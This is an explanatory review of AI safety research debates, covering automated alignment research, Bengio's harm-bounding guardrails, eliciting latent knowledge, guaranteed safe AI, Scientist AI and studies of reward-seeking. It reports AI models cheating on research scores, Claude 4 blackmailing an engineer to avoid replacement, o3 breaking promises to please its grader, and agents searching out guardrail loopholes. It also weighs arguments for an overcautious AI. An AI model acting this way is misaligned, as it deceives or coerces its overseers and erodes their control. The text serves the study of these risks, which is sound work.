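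Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers too, but the contest was uneven. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts and could learn from each, while the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the methods of six researchers, but its best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

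In another test, a weaker version of Claude worked on an early copy of a stronger version that had not had most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, the weaker version found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap. The fully trained version that Anthropic had released was at 72 percent.

These results favor Christiano and Karnofsky over Yudkowsky's remark about noise. When people can measure a failure, repeated attempts reduce it, and the fixes generalize at least a little. But none of the models could have overpowered anyone, so the study didn't test the step from safe to dangerous conditions. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Byrnes doubts. Another copy of Claude read about 1,600 records of the research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating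 because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

In the other study, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AIs can judge which research is worth doing. They collected 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for an experienced human.

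Sixty percent of 92 is about 55, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about 4 percent of the time. Since this was the best score among several models, luck may explain a good part of it. But the models might do better with more effort. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* calculated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the models had written little and couldn't search the web.

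The human score of 77 percent is well above chance, which counts against the claim that the field has no shared sense of quality. But an expert would still differ from the preferred answer nearly a quarter of the time, even though the designers looked for pairs on which experts tended to agree. The test measures agreement, and experts who share a mistaken idea of what matters will agree with one another too, so Yudkowsky could accept the result without changing his mind. To answer him, researchers would have to show that the proposals experts prefer later turn out to work.

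Together, the studies suggest that AIs are good at raising a score but poor at deciding which scores deserve attention. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why this could be dangerous even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. A safety case combines many results, and people may treat them as independent when they aren't. Suppose five checks each miss a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, all five miss it once in 3,125 cases. But if they share an assumption that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and all of them fail when it is wrong, they all miss the flaw at least once in ten cases. Copies of one model, which have the same training, are especially likely to share assumptions. Human researchers share blind spots too, but automation could make the problem worse.

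Checking alignment research done by AIs is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes. People who read them often misunderstood what had happened. When told to raise a score, the models sometimes cheated blatantly, and nobody could predict when. The models also often misunderstood the question that the score stood for. If companies did put a third of their research budgets into safety, AIs would probably do much of the extra work, and a good part of the money would have to go to people who check that work.

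## Bengio's harm bounds and the problem of reading what a model knows, 2024

Since an AI may behave well only during tests, Bengio proposed in 2024 that developers add a guardrail, a component that estimates the chance of harm from each action an AI proposes and blocks the action if the chance is too high. He wanted the estimate to come with a mathematical guarantee. The longtime safety researchers who replied on LessWrong raised few objections to the mathematics, but they thought it left out the hard part, which is finding out what a model of the world implies about harm.

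### Many hypotheses instead of one

Bengio had sketched the idea in a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, and he published a fuller plan, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, on 26 February 2024. The plan starts from a fault in ordinary training, which usually produces a network that relies on one explanation of the data and leaves out others that fit equally well. If the explanations disagree about a new situation, the network can be confidently wrong. Bengio thought this was unacceptable when the question was whether an action would kill people.

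His remedy, as in the 2023 essay, was to keep many hypotheses and weight them by their posterior probability. Each hypothesis would be a computer program, and each extra bit in the program's length would halve its starting weight. The AI must reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. He reasoned that the correct hypothesis should be among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts major harm, the correct one doesn't either.

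The AI would also have to work out what counts as harm. Bengio suggested starting from a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and having the AI consider every plausible interpretation of it. He didn't want people to label examples of harm instead, because a network could fit the labels too closely and miss the idea behind them.

Under the rule, the AI multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the chance of harm under that hypothesis, and rejects the action if any product exceeds a threshold. Suppose the translation assistant proposes deleting an old folder to free disk space.

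| What the folder may hold | Posterior | Chance of serious harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drafts | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Copies of files stored elsewhere | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| The only copy of the company's accounts | 2% | 99% | 1.98% |

At a threshold of 1 percent, the third row is enough to stop the deletion. But the rule is never more cautious than a guardrail that simply averages the hypotheses. Averaging gives the ordinary estimate of the chance of harm, which is the sum of the products, 2.47 percent here. The sum can't be smaller than its largest term, so averaging blocks everything that Bengio's rule blocks at the same threshold, and sometimes more. If a thousand hypotheses had a posterior of 0.1 percent each and half of them predicted certain harm, no product would exceed 0.1 percent, and the rule would allow an action with a 50 percent chance of harm. Bengio could set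 the threshold much lower, but his paper that August used a better rule.

### Hypotheses the AI fails to consider

Bengio still planned to have a neural network estimate the posterior. If its estimates improved with size and training, as he expected, more computing power would make the system safer. In most accounts of AI risk, more computing power increases the danger.

The network will still make mistakes. If it gives a bad hypothesis too much weight, the AI becomes more cautious than necessary, which is tolerable. Bengio's main worry was a "missing mode," a hypothesis that deserves a lot of weight but gets almost none. Sampling from the network won't reveal the gap, because the network will hardly ever produce the missing hypothesis. He proposed making the network explore hypotheses more widely, as some learning systems do with actions, and having the AI read all of the scientific literature.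 The AI should then foresee any harm that a person could have foreseen using a published theory that fits the data.

This would help most with dangers people already understand. An AI that invents a new technology may create dangers that no one has written about. Bengio accepted that the system could still lack theories that humans lack too.

He wanted the hypotheses to be readable as well. Training would favor hypotheses that the AI could translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. He also expected the preference for short descriptions to help, since a hypothesis that builds on a known theory can be described partly by reference to that theory, which makes its description shorter than that of an entirely new one.

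### The August bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues asked what an AI could guarantee if it had the true posterior. They explained the idea with a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory of the world. One is right, but nobody knows which. In a vote, the member who is right may be outvoted, but if the committee always adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, its estimate can't be lower than the right one. Since some members are more credible than others, the paper's rules also account for how plausible each theory is.

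The simpler of its two main results assumes independent observations from a process that never changes. The chance of harm under a theory τ is *h*(τ). The guardrail finds the theory τ′ with the largest product of posterior and harm, as in the table, but then uses *h*(τ′) as its estimate. For the folder, the estimate is 99 percent instead of 1.98 percent.

With enough data *D*, the true theory τ* becomes the most probable one. From then on,

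P(τ* | *D*) × *h*(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | *D*) × *h*(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | *D*) × *h*(τ*)

The first step holds because no theory is more probable than τ*, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | *D*) gives *h*(τ′) ≥ *h*(τ*), so the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An AI that acts in the world changes what it observes, so the paper's other result drops the assumption that observations are independent. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. The guardrail's estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. In the folder example, an α of 0.05 keeps the first two rows and gives an estimate of 5 percent, while an α of 0.01 keeps all three and gives 99 percent.

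If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the weight of the true theory before any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low, at any time or in any situation. Bengio and colleagues explain why by comparison with a stock. If nobody can expect to profit by holding the stock, the chance that its price ever reaches 20 times what you paid is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise you could buy it, sell at that price and come out ahead on average. One divided by the posterior of the true theory behaves like the price of such a stock. So there is at most a 5 percent chance that bad luck in the data will ever push the true theory below a twentieth of its starting weight, and α can be set low enough for the guardrail to keep that theory.

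### When the truth is not in the set

Both results require the true theory to be among those the AI considers, with a starting weight above zero. The paper's appendix gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two theories, say that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or that it does so 40 percent of the time. Once there have been 12 more heads than tails, the reasoner is over 99 percent sure that the coin favors heads. If tails later pull ahead by as much, it will be equally sure that the coin favors tails. It will keep swinging forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

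A 2026 forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular. To know that the set contains an adequate theory of everything relevant to harm, developers would have to check that the AI understands the world adequately, which is most of what they wanted the guarantee to establish. The post still calls the theorem a real advance because it makes the remaining problem precise.

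Bengio's February plan offers a way out of the circle in principle, because it placed no limit on the size or form of the hypotheses. A set that contains every possible program contains the true theory if any program can express it. But α then has to be extremely small. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its starting weight is about 2^(−100), and a guarantee with 95 percent confidence requires an α below about 4 × 10^(−32). The guardrail would have to act on nearly any theory that the data hadn't ruled out. And 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text, far too few for a theory of the world. Developers who choose a smaller set can use a larger α, but then they have to trust that the set contains the truth, which is the complaint made in the post. In either case they have to guess P(τ*), because they don't know which theory is true.

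### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and his co-authors tested the guardrails on a game simple enough that they could calculate the posterior exactly. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. The agent initially considers all 1,024 possible lists equally likely, and it favors the arms it expects to pay best.

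If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers set the limit at about the best arm's expected payout, so that profit and safety conflict. A game lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, the guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a cutoff, and if it blocks all ten, the game ends.

The researchers ran 10,000 games with each of the two new rules, with a guardrail that averages over the theories, and with one that was given the hidden list. The guardrail with the list almost eliminated explosions when the cutoff was strict, but at a cutoff of 10 percent even this guardrail let many agents die, because small risks add up. An agent that took a 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls would die 93 percent of the time. To keep the risk for the whole game under 10 percent, the risk per pull has to stay below about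 0.4 percent. An AI that performs millions of actions would need a far stricter limit.

The performance of the rule with the stronger guarantee depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the rule rejected few pulls and the agents often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected nearly every pull, so the agents were safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, and sometimes earned less with more deaths. The other rule, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, was also very cautious.

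In this game, the theorem gives 95 percent confidence only if α is below about 0.00005 (0.05 divided by 1,024). The estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this does not justify a larger α. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of pulls that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. Its good overall record came from safer pulls, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

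The game also leaves out the difficulty the critics had in mind. Harm in the game is a payout above the limit, so once the AI has the odds of each payout, it can calculate the odds of harm.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described that difficulty. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the diamond's owner watches through a camera. Developers train a model to predict what the camera will show after any series of actions, then choose the series with the best-looking predicted picture. That series might let a thief take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. The owner couldn't detect the theft from the picture, but a model good enough to predict the picture in detail probably represents somewhere that the diamond is gone. Getting the model to report the theft is an example of eliciting latent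 knowledge, or ELK.

The obvious approach is to train a second network, a reporter, to read the model's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond there?" People can grade the answers only in cases where they know the truth. A reporter that learned to answer truthfully would do well in those cases, but so would one that learned to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. This is the problem of wrong generalization again, because the second reporter would say the diamond was there when the camera showed only the photograph.

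After someone copied Bengio's February plan to LessWrong, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that nearly all the interesting work was in finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm. He called this a very general version of ELK. ELK's vault example involves one kind of quick loss, while Bengio's guardrail has to recognize every kind of catastrophe, including those that take years to develop. Bayesian inference favors the hypotheses that best predict the data, and the best of these may accurately model the thief, the photograph and the empty vault yet contain nothing people can recognize as a theft.

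Bengio's answer was to make hypotheses readable, and Greenblatt thought this was the valuable part of the plan. Greenblatt wanted someone to build a model that people could understand and that predicted something difficult, such as the next word of a text, as well as an ordinary network does. He feared that researchers would spend their time on probability estimates instead. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, doubted that the Bayesian method would make hypotheses readable, since large Bayesian networks are no easier to read than other large networks.

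A readable theory might not be enough either. As Bengio noted, the laws of quantum physics are short, but no one can solve them exactly for more than a few atoms. A chemist who understands those laws perfectly still can't deduce from them whether a new compound is poisonous. The AI would have to work that out and report it honestly, so its owners would again be relying on the reporter.

The August paper contains a version of the diamond problem. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which "harm" means that harm occurred with one in which it means that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor the right one. If someone tampers with the records, the data will favor the wrong one. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until the first failure, and if the right theory counts tampering as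 harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This works only if the right theory was in the set from the start and people can trust its predictions.

In the LessWrong post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Matt MacDermott introduced the paper, which he had co-written. He expected readers to say that many cautious rules would work given a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and to ask whether the hard part was building one, which includes solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to get the estimates of harm. He answered, "Yes, I think so," and added that Bengio would probably agree. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The critics were therefore right about what the theorem leaves unsolved, but its authors hadn't claimed to solve those problems.

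### Covering the right measure of harm

One LessWrong reader thought Bengio's approach might avoid the ELK problem. Instead of training one reporter and hoping it had learned to answer the right question, developers could train a wide range of them and reject an action if any plausible one reported harm. In the vault example, one reporter might count it as harm if the diamond is gone, and another if the camera doesn't show the diamond. Taping up the photograph is harmless by the second measure but harmful by the first, so the AI would refuse. Nobody has to know which measure is right, as long as the right one is in the range.

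The former member of Russell's Berkeley center who had pointed out earlier work on the idea replied that a range containing every possible measure of harm would certainly be safe but would make the AI "completely useless," because for any action, some measure in the range would forbid it. Developers would need a range wide enough to include the right measure but narrow enough to let the AI work. The former member thought that finding such a range could go wrong in about as many ways as finding the single right measure.

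Greenblatt gave the example of a measure that predicts harm whenever a person wouldn't understand what is going on. It would be hard to exclude because it is short and may agree with people's judgments on every case they can label, since they can label only what they understand. Suppose it has a weight of 3 percent and the guardrail stops any action if more than 1 percent of the weight predicts harm. The guardrail then forbids every action that people find confusing, which for an AI more capable than people could include nearly all its useful work. If the developers raise the threshold to 4 percent, the AI can work again, but it will also ignore a correct warning of theft that has a weight of 3 percent, because the guardrail considers only the weights.

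This is the strongest objection to the idea of covering the right measure. To overcome it, developers would need something like a solution to ELK to distinguish warnings caused by confusion from warnings of real danger.

### Would twenty models do as well?

Greenblatt also doubted that the posterior was worth estimating. Engineers already have an easier method, the ensemble, in which they train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. He regarded each network as roughly one random draw from the posterior. If so, an ensemble should work nearly as well as the full calculation, except for hypotheses too improbable to appear in the sample.

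If a fraction *q* of the posterior predicts harm, the probability that all *N* independent draws in an ensemble miss it is (1 − *q*)^*N*, which falls as the ensemble grows.

| Share of the posterior that predicts harm | 4 models all miss it | 20 models all miss it | 300 models all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 1% | almost never |
| 5% | 81% | 36% | almost never |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 5% |

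Twenty models are therefore enough to catch a danger that a fifth of the posterior predicts, but they miss one that only 5 percent predicts more than a third of the time. An ensemble of four would miss it about four times out of five. If catastrophes are most likely to come from dangers that seem improbable, the full posterior has an advantage.

Greenblatt accepted this point but thought other problems would arise first. At weights that low, there are also measures such as "people would be confused", so an AI that attended to all of them could hardly act. Bengio's method is most useful for dangers that are too improbable for an ensemble to find but more probable than the false alarms, and nobody in the discussion showed that there are many of these.

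The reader who had defended covering the right measure replied that a posterior would let developers choose how improbable a warning must be before they ignore it, and adjust that threshold to the stakes. Greenblatt answered that they can already adjust the threshold of an ordinary network. The former Berkeley researcher offered a little evidence for Greenblatt's point, recalling that in 2021 Adam Gleave had attached a small Bayesian component to a large language model at DeepMind, and that it did no better than an ensemble on the tasks Gleave tried. A much better approximation of the posterior might still help.

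The argument continued in a forum thread on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper Bengio had co-written. A defender of the paper pointed out that networks are often confidently wrong in new situations. One trained to distinguish types of tank learned to distinguish night from day, and another meant to detect criminals learned to detect smiles. The defender said small ensembles don't help much in practice. Greenblatt replied that a Bayesian method would make the same mistakes if it started with the same preferences among networks. He also worried less about a confused AI than about one that represents the danger correctly and doesn't report it.

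Greenblatt also asked how an AI that had to satisfy a million models would ever do anything. The defender answered that models can disagree about details and agree on what matters. Any particular floor plan for a randomly chosen building has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door. This is a good reply to the worry about numbers, but it doesn't help with the measure that equates confusion with harm, because a substantial share of the models may agree on that measure too.

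### In defense of an overcautious AI

Other readers of the February plan thought refusing to act could itself be harmful. In the trolley problem, for example, Bengio's AI would never pull the lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one.

Byrnes, who would later defend both sides of the wider dispute over alignment, didn't see this as a problem. If you have a very powerful AI that you can't put in charge of a burning airplane, he wrote, "that's … fine, right?" He thought it could leave emergencies to people and still invent technologies, including a safer successor. He also thought it was probably good for an AI to feel, as people do, less responsible for harm it hadn't caused, because an AI that wanted to correct every distant injustice would be hard to control. Someone replied that this could go wrong if AIs were already running much of the world, because doing nothing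 might then be disastrous.

Byrnes saw more danger in an AI that could find no acceptable action. Its programmers would probably make it gradually less cautious until it started doing useful work. By then it would be relying on the judgment that all the likely hypotheses predict no major harm, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The slot machine shows how strong the temptation to reduce caution could be, since the settings that made the guardrail safest also left the agent with little to gain.

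His defense works best if even a very cautious guardrail would permit some useful work. Such a guardrail may not permit designing a successor AI, because people would find much of the design confusing and its effects would be hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the AI. This might establish that the demonstrated actions are safe, but it would help less with actions that no mentor could perform or understand.

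Another of their open problems is that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the guardrail. A network that estimates harm will make some errors, and an agent that searches through many plans for one the guardrail will pass is in effect searching for those errors. If the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent dangerous plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes a posterior with no errors.

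### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio's guardrail is one version of a broader program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes designs with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. Bengio would use probabilities over many world models, while Dalrymple hoped for stricter proofs, such as a certificate that no plausible hypothesis gives a chance of harm above a certain level.

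Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that it would land. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He thought that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 the state of the art was simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar complaint about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, though he liked the idea of using AI to write verified software.

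Dickson attacked a stronger claim than most of the program needs. As Agustin Martinez Suñe replied, the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, and a specification can allow a small, stated probability of harm. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who helped write the original paper, added that a model can be reliable without being detailed. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor could compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler, safer system when they diverged. This is a sensible way to find out that the model is wrong, at least when the first error isn't fatal. One critic thought that planning for such a monitor was pointless if there was really a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the model.

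The program looks most promising for narrow specifications. The defender in the thread with Greenblatt suggested proving that an AI will never copy itself to an outside computer or tamper with a particular sensor. Such proofs might not require a model of the whole world. Greenblatt thought that a model able to check things people can't would have to be about as capable as the AI itself. For instance, it would have to distinguish safe code from code with a hidden security flaw that the AI had found and people hadn't.

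Human behavior is even harder to model. Ammann suggested that the approach suits AIs that may be unsafe for people to deal with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post asked how anyone would write a reliable model of human psychology, or a specification that ruled out exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work such AIs could do if they were used only for tasks with provable answers.

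## Whether a predictor can stay a non-agent: the Scientist AI plan of 2025

A guardrail with its own goals might approve whatever served them, even if its mathematics were good, so Bengio wanted the system that estimates harm to have no goals. On 21 February 2025, he and his colleagues released a design for such a system, Scientist AI, which developed the "AI scientists" of his 2023 essay. The older debate about tool AI had mostly been about how people would turn tools into agents. Readers of the new plan also asked whether a predictor could become an agent on its own.

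### Theories first, then answers

The design combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what causes what and weights them by posterior probability, as in the 2023 essay. The inference machine averages over the theories to estimate the probability of an answer given a question. Bengio and colleagues separate the two because it usually takes much less information to describe a world than to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, for example, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate as many practice examples as the inference machine needs, including dangerous situations that rarely appear in real data.

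A language model learns to continue text, whether or not the text is true. The Scientist AI would treat each sentence in its data as something a person wrote, and look for the reason they wrote it. A builder may have called a bridge safe because it was, or because he wanted to be paid. Looking for these hidden causes is also the plan's answer to ELK, but it works only if people can recognize the causes the system finds. Greenblatt had doubted a year earlier that they could.

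Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI. It could help scientists by suggesting theories and experiments, or serve as a guardrail for other developers' agents. It could also help people find out whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. Bengio and colleagues don't want to ask an agent that question, because it might secretly build its own aims into the design. They would begin by adapting an existing language model as a guardrail, in case dangerous agents arrive soon. The full system would take longer, because they want to train it from scratch to avoid the human tendencies existing models have picked up.

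Later in 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to carry out the plan without commercial pressure. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compared the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced as one reason for urgency. He also hoped to use the Scientist AI eventually as the basis for safe agents.

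### Removing the goals

The paper says an agent has three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another that the evidence doesn't force. A classifier that developers train only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it does have one if they count one category twice as heavily as another. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.

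Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to cause the disasters they fear, so removing any one of the three would prevent most of those disasters. They keep the intelligence, try to eliminate the goals, and limit the system's actions to stating probabilities.

The plan includes several safeguards meant to stop goals from returning. The training data is fixed, so the system can't raise its score by changing the world. Each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer for the effects it would have. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. People can also ask it to predict a world in which it doesn't exist, or in which nobody reads its answer.

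The preference for short theories should also help, because a theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have. But this penalty applies to the theories that the network produces, not to the network itself. Bengio and colleagues add that a network with limited computing power would predict less well if it used some of that power for a secret plan. That is a good reason to doubt that an elaborate plan would survive training, though a simple bias might need almost no computing power.

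One LessWrong reader listed objections while working through the paper. The reader thought its definition of an agent left out systems that act as though they have goals, even if no goal is written anywhere inside them. The reader also expected that checking that a system has no preferences would be very hard, and doubted that a vaguely worded question has a single correct probability.

### The chess classifier

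The main exchange about the plan took place on the Alignment Forum, where Bengio and colleagues had posted a summary. A commenter liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The paper calls a chess program goal-directed because the program prefers winning to losing. The commenter pointed out that anyone could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. If someone then plays its highest-graded moves, the classifier becomes a chess player without any internal change. Likewise, you can view a language model as only predicting the next word, but you learn little about what it can do that way.

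The commenter also doubted that a system that generates theories about the world would be unaware of its own situation, since a powerful enough system would probably form theories about itself. Any mismatch between its picture of the world and reality could then work like a lasting goal, even if the system had no hidden aims and never made a false prediction.

Another objection was to the claim that each question has one correct answer. Several models of the world might fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system might be free to pick among them. A perfectly trained system could not choose, because it would have to average over all the models. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a real network will only approximate the average, so it would still have some freedom to choose.

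MacDermott, one of the paper's authors, replied that its arguments represented Bengio's views, and offered his own. He thought a system was more likely to become a dangerous agent the more its training rewards outcomes, the longer those outcomes take to arrive, the tighter its feedback loop with the world, and the more of the world lies between the system and the result. His extreme case was a system that takes many actions a second for years and earns reward when a company's stock price rises, which would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it became competent. He considered reinforcement learning for today's language models much less likely to produce a dangerous agent, and ranked lowest the systems that developers score directly on their outputs, whatever those outputs cause.

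He conceded that an agent could still appear at the bottom, by accident or because someone trained a predictor to copy an agent. But he couldn't see how anyone could think this was as likely there as at the top.

The commenter agreed that agency was a spectrum and that the proposals would probably all make systems less agentic, but expected agents to emerge more easily than MacDermott did. People could easily build one by accident as soon as a predictor's answers had regular effects on the world. A system that learned to predict deceptive people might also apply what it had learned to itself. Bengio's psychologist can study a sociopath safely because she already has her own character, and it isn't clear what in a network would provide the same protection. Like the LessWrong reader, the commenter doubted that the safeguards would hold against a system far more capable than whoever was checking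 it.

In another thread under the post, someone argued that the Scientist AI would be an agent if people planned to act on its advice in any way. A defender of the plan replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to bring about an outcome, even when people try to prevent it. An agent therefore has to change its outputs when people change how they respond to it, whereas an oracle's answers should stay the same because they depend only on what is true.

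This gives a way to decide the chess case. Suppose the system knows that a player will always choose the move it grades lowest. A classifier trained for accuracy will grade the moves as before, and the player will lose. An agent that wanted the player to win would reverse its grades. So the classifier isn't an agent, but the classifier combined with a person who always plays its top move works like one. Another commenter worried about that combination, since many people would ask an oracle for a robot's code and put it straight into the robot. Those people could still stop, and an oracle that met the definition would have no reason to prevent them.

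### Evidence from reinforcement learning

MacDermott had appealed to common sense, but researchers have since tested a small part of his spectrum. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning leads models to pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores them. Researchers usually can't tell this from training scores, just as they couldn't use scores to distinguish the translation system aimed at accuracy from the one aimed at approval.

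So the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of made-up documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt, or take them as a sign that it was being tested. Then they gave both copies a coding task that neither could finish without breaking an explicit promise.

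They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on matters as trivial as the style of quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' behavior changed much less over the run. This suggests that they had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at following whatever they read.

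Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward-seeking with cheating. A model might consider faking a test result, decide that a grader would notice, and do honest work instead. That model is still seeking reward, and its good behavior depends on what it believes about the grader.

The o3 results fit MacDermott's claim that rewarding outcomes moves a system toward agency, but they cover only a small part of the spectrum. Both versions had already been through some reinforcement learning, so neither was a pure predictor. The study varied the amount of this training and didn't test what happens when outcomes take longer to arrive. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, so more training of this kind evidently doesn't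 produce reward-seeking in every model.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer tried to explain why such a trait would spread. Hendrycks had used the Price equation for populations of AIs, and they derived a version of it for the changes within one model during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of its attempts at a task, and these attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the others. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the 20 percent becomes 0.12/0.52, or about 23 percent, after one round. It passes half in the eighth round, although nobody rewarded thinking about the grader. The researchers found that their version of the equation closely tracked what happened in real models.

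In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a similar framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The variety of the tasks may matter too. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, concluded that reward-seeking is the easiest thing for a model to learn if it carries over between tasks more easily than the model learns the skills for each one. If 1,000 rounds of training are divided evenly among 10 kinds of task, a skill useful for only one kind gets 100 rounds of practice, while a strategy that works for all of them gets 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the specialized skill gets only 10 rounds and the general strategy still gets 1,000. Such strategies needn't be bad. The discussion under the post also mentioned arithmetic, which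 is probably useful for almost every task too.

This is only partly reassuring for Bengio, because a Scientist AI would answer questions about everything, so its training would be extremely varied and general strategies might spread in it as well. The obvious one is to give whatever answer scores best. With a fixed set of data, that mostly means being accurate, but where the data contains a mistake that nobody has noticed, it means repeating the mistake. A predictor that did this would mislead people without trying to gain anything from them, and would be much less dangerous than an agent that will break promises for reward.

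### The price of giving up agency

A third commenter on the Alignment Forum accepted the spectrum but asked whether limiting agency could indirectly encourage it. Because agency is useful, a system near the bottom of the spectrum will probably need more computing power to reach a given ability, such as curing cancer. If developers need that ability to compete or satisfy customers, they will have to supply the extra power, which may itself make agency more likely. As an extreme comparison, the commenter said that developers could give up ordinary training and draw a network's settings at random until a set happened to work, but that nobody thinks this would be safer.

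Suppose the chance that goals emerge is proportional to computing power and, with equal computing power, is a tenth as high for a predictor as for an agent. A predictor that needs five times as much computing power as an agent to do the same work would then carry half the agent's risk, and one that needs 20 times as much would carry twice the agent's risk.

Bengio and colleagues would reject the first assumption, since they expect more computing power to make the Scientist AI safer. The commenter thought that finding the net effect might take experiments, and that the effect might depend on the ability developers were aiming for. Nobody in the thread had measured how much extra power a predictor needs.

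The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argued that a Scientist AI would lack some abilities no matter how much computing power it had. Its author pointed out that nobody can work out causes from observations alone, without acting on the world or making assumptions about causes. If hospital records show that people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Both explanations can fit the records perfectly, and a million more records of the same kind won't show which is right. The author concluded that a system that learns only from conditional probabilities can't do what its designers want, and that laboratories whose AIs are free to explore will stay ahead of it.

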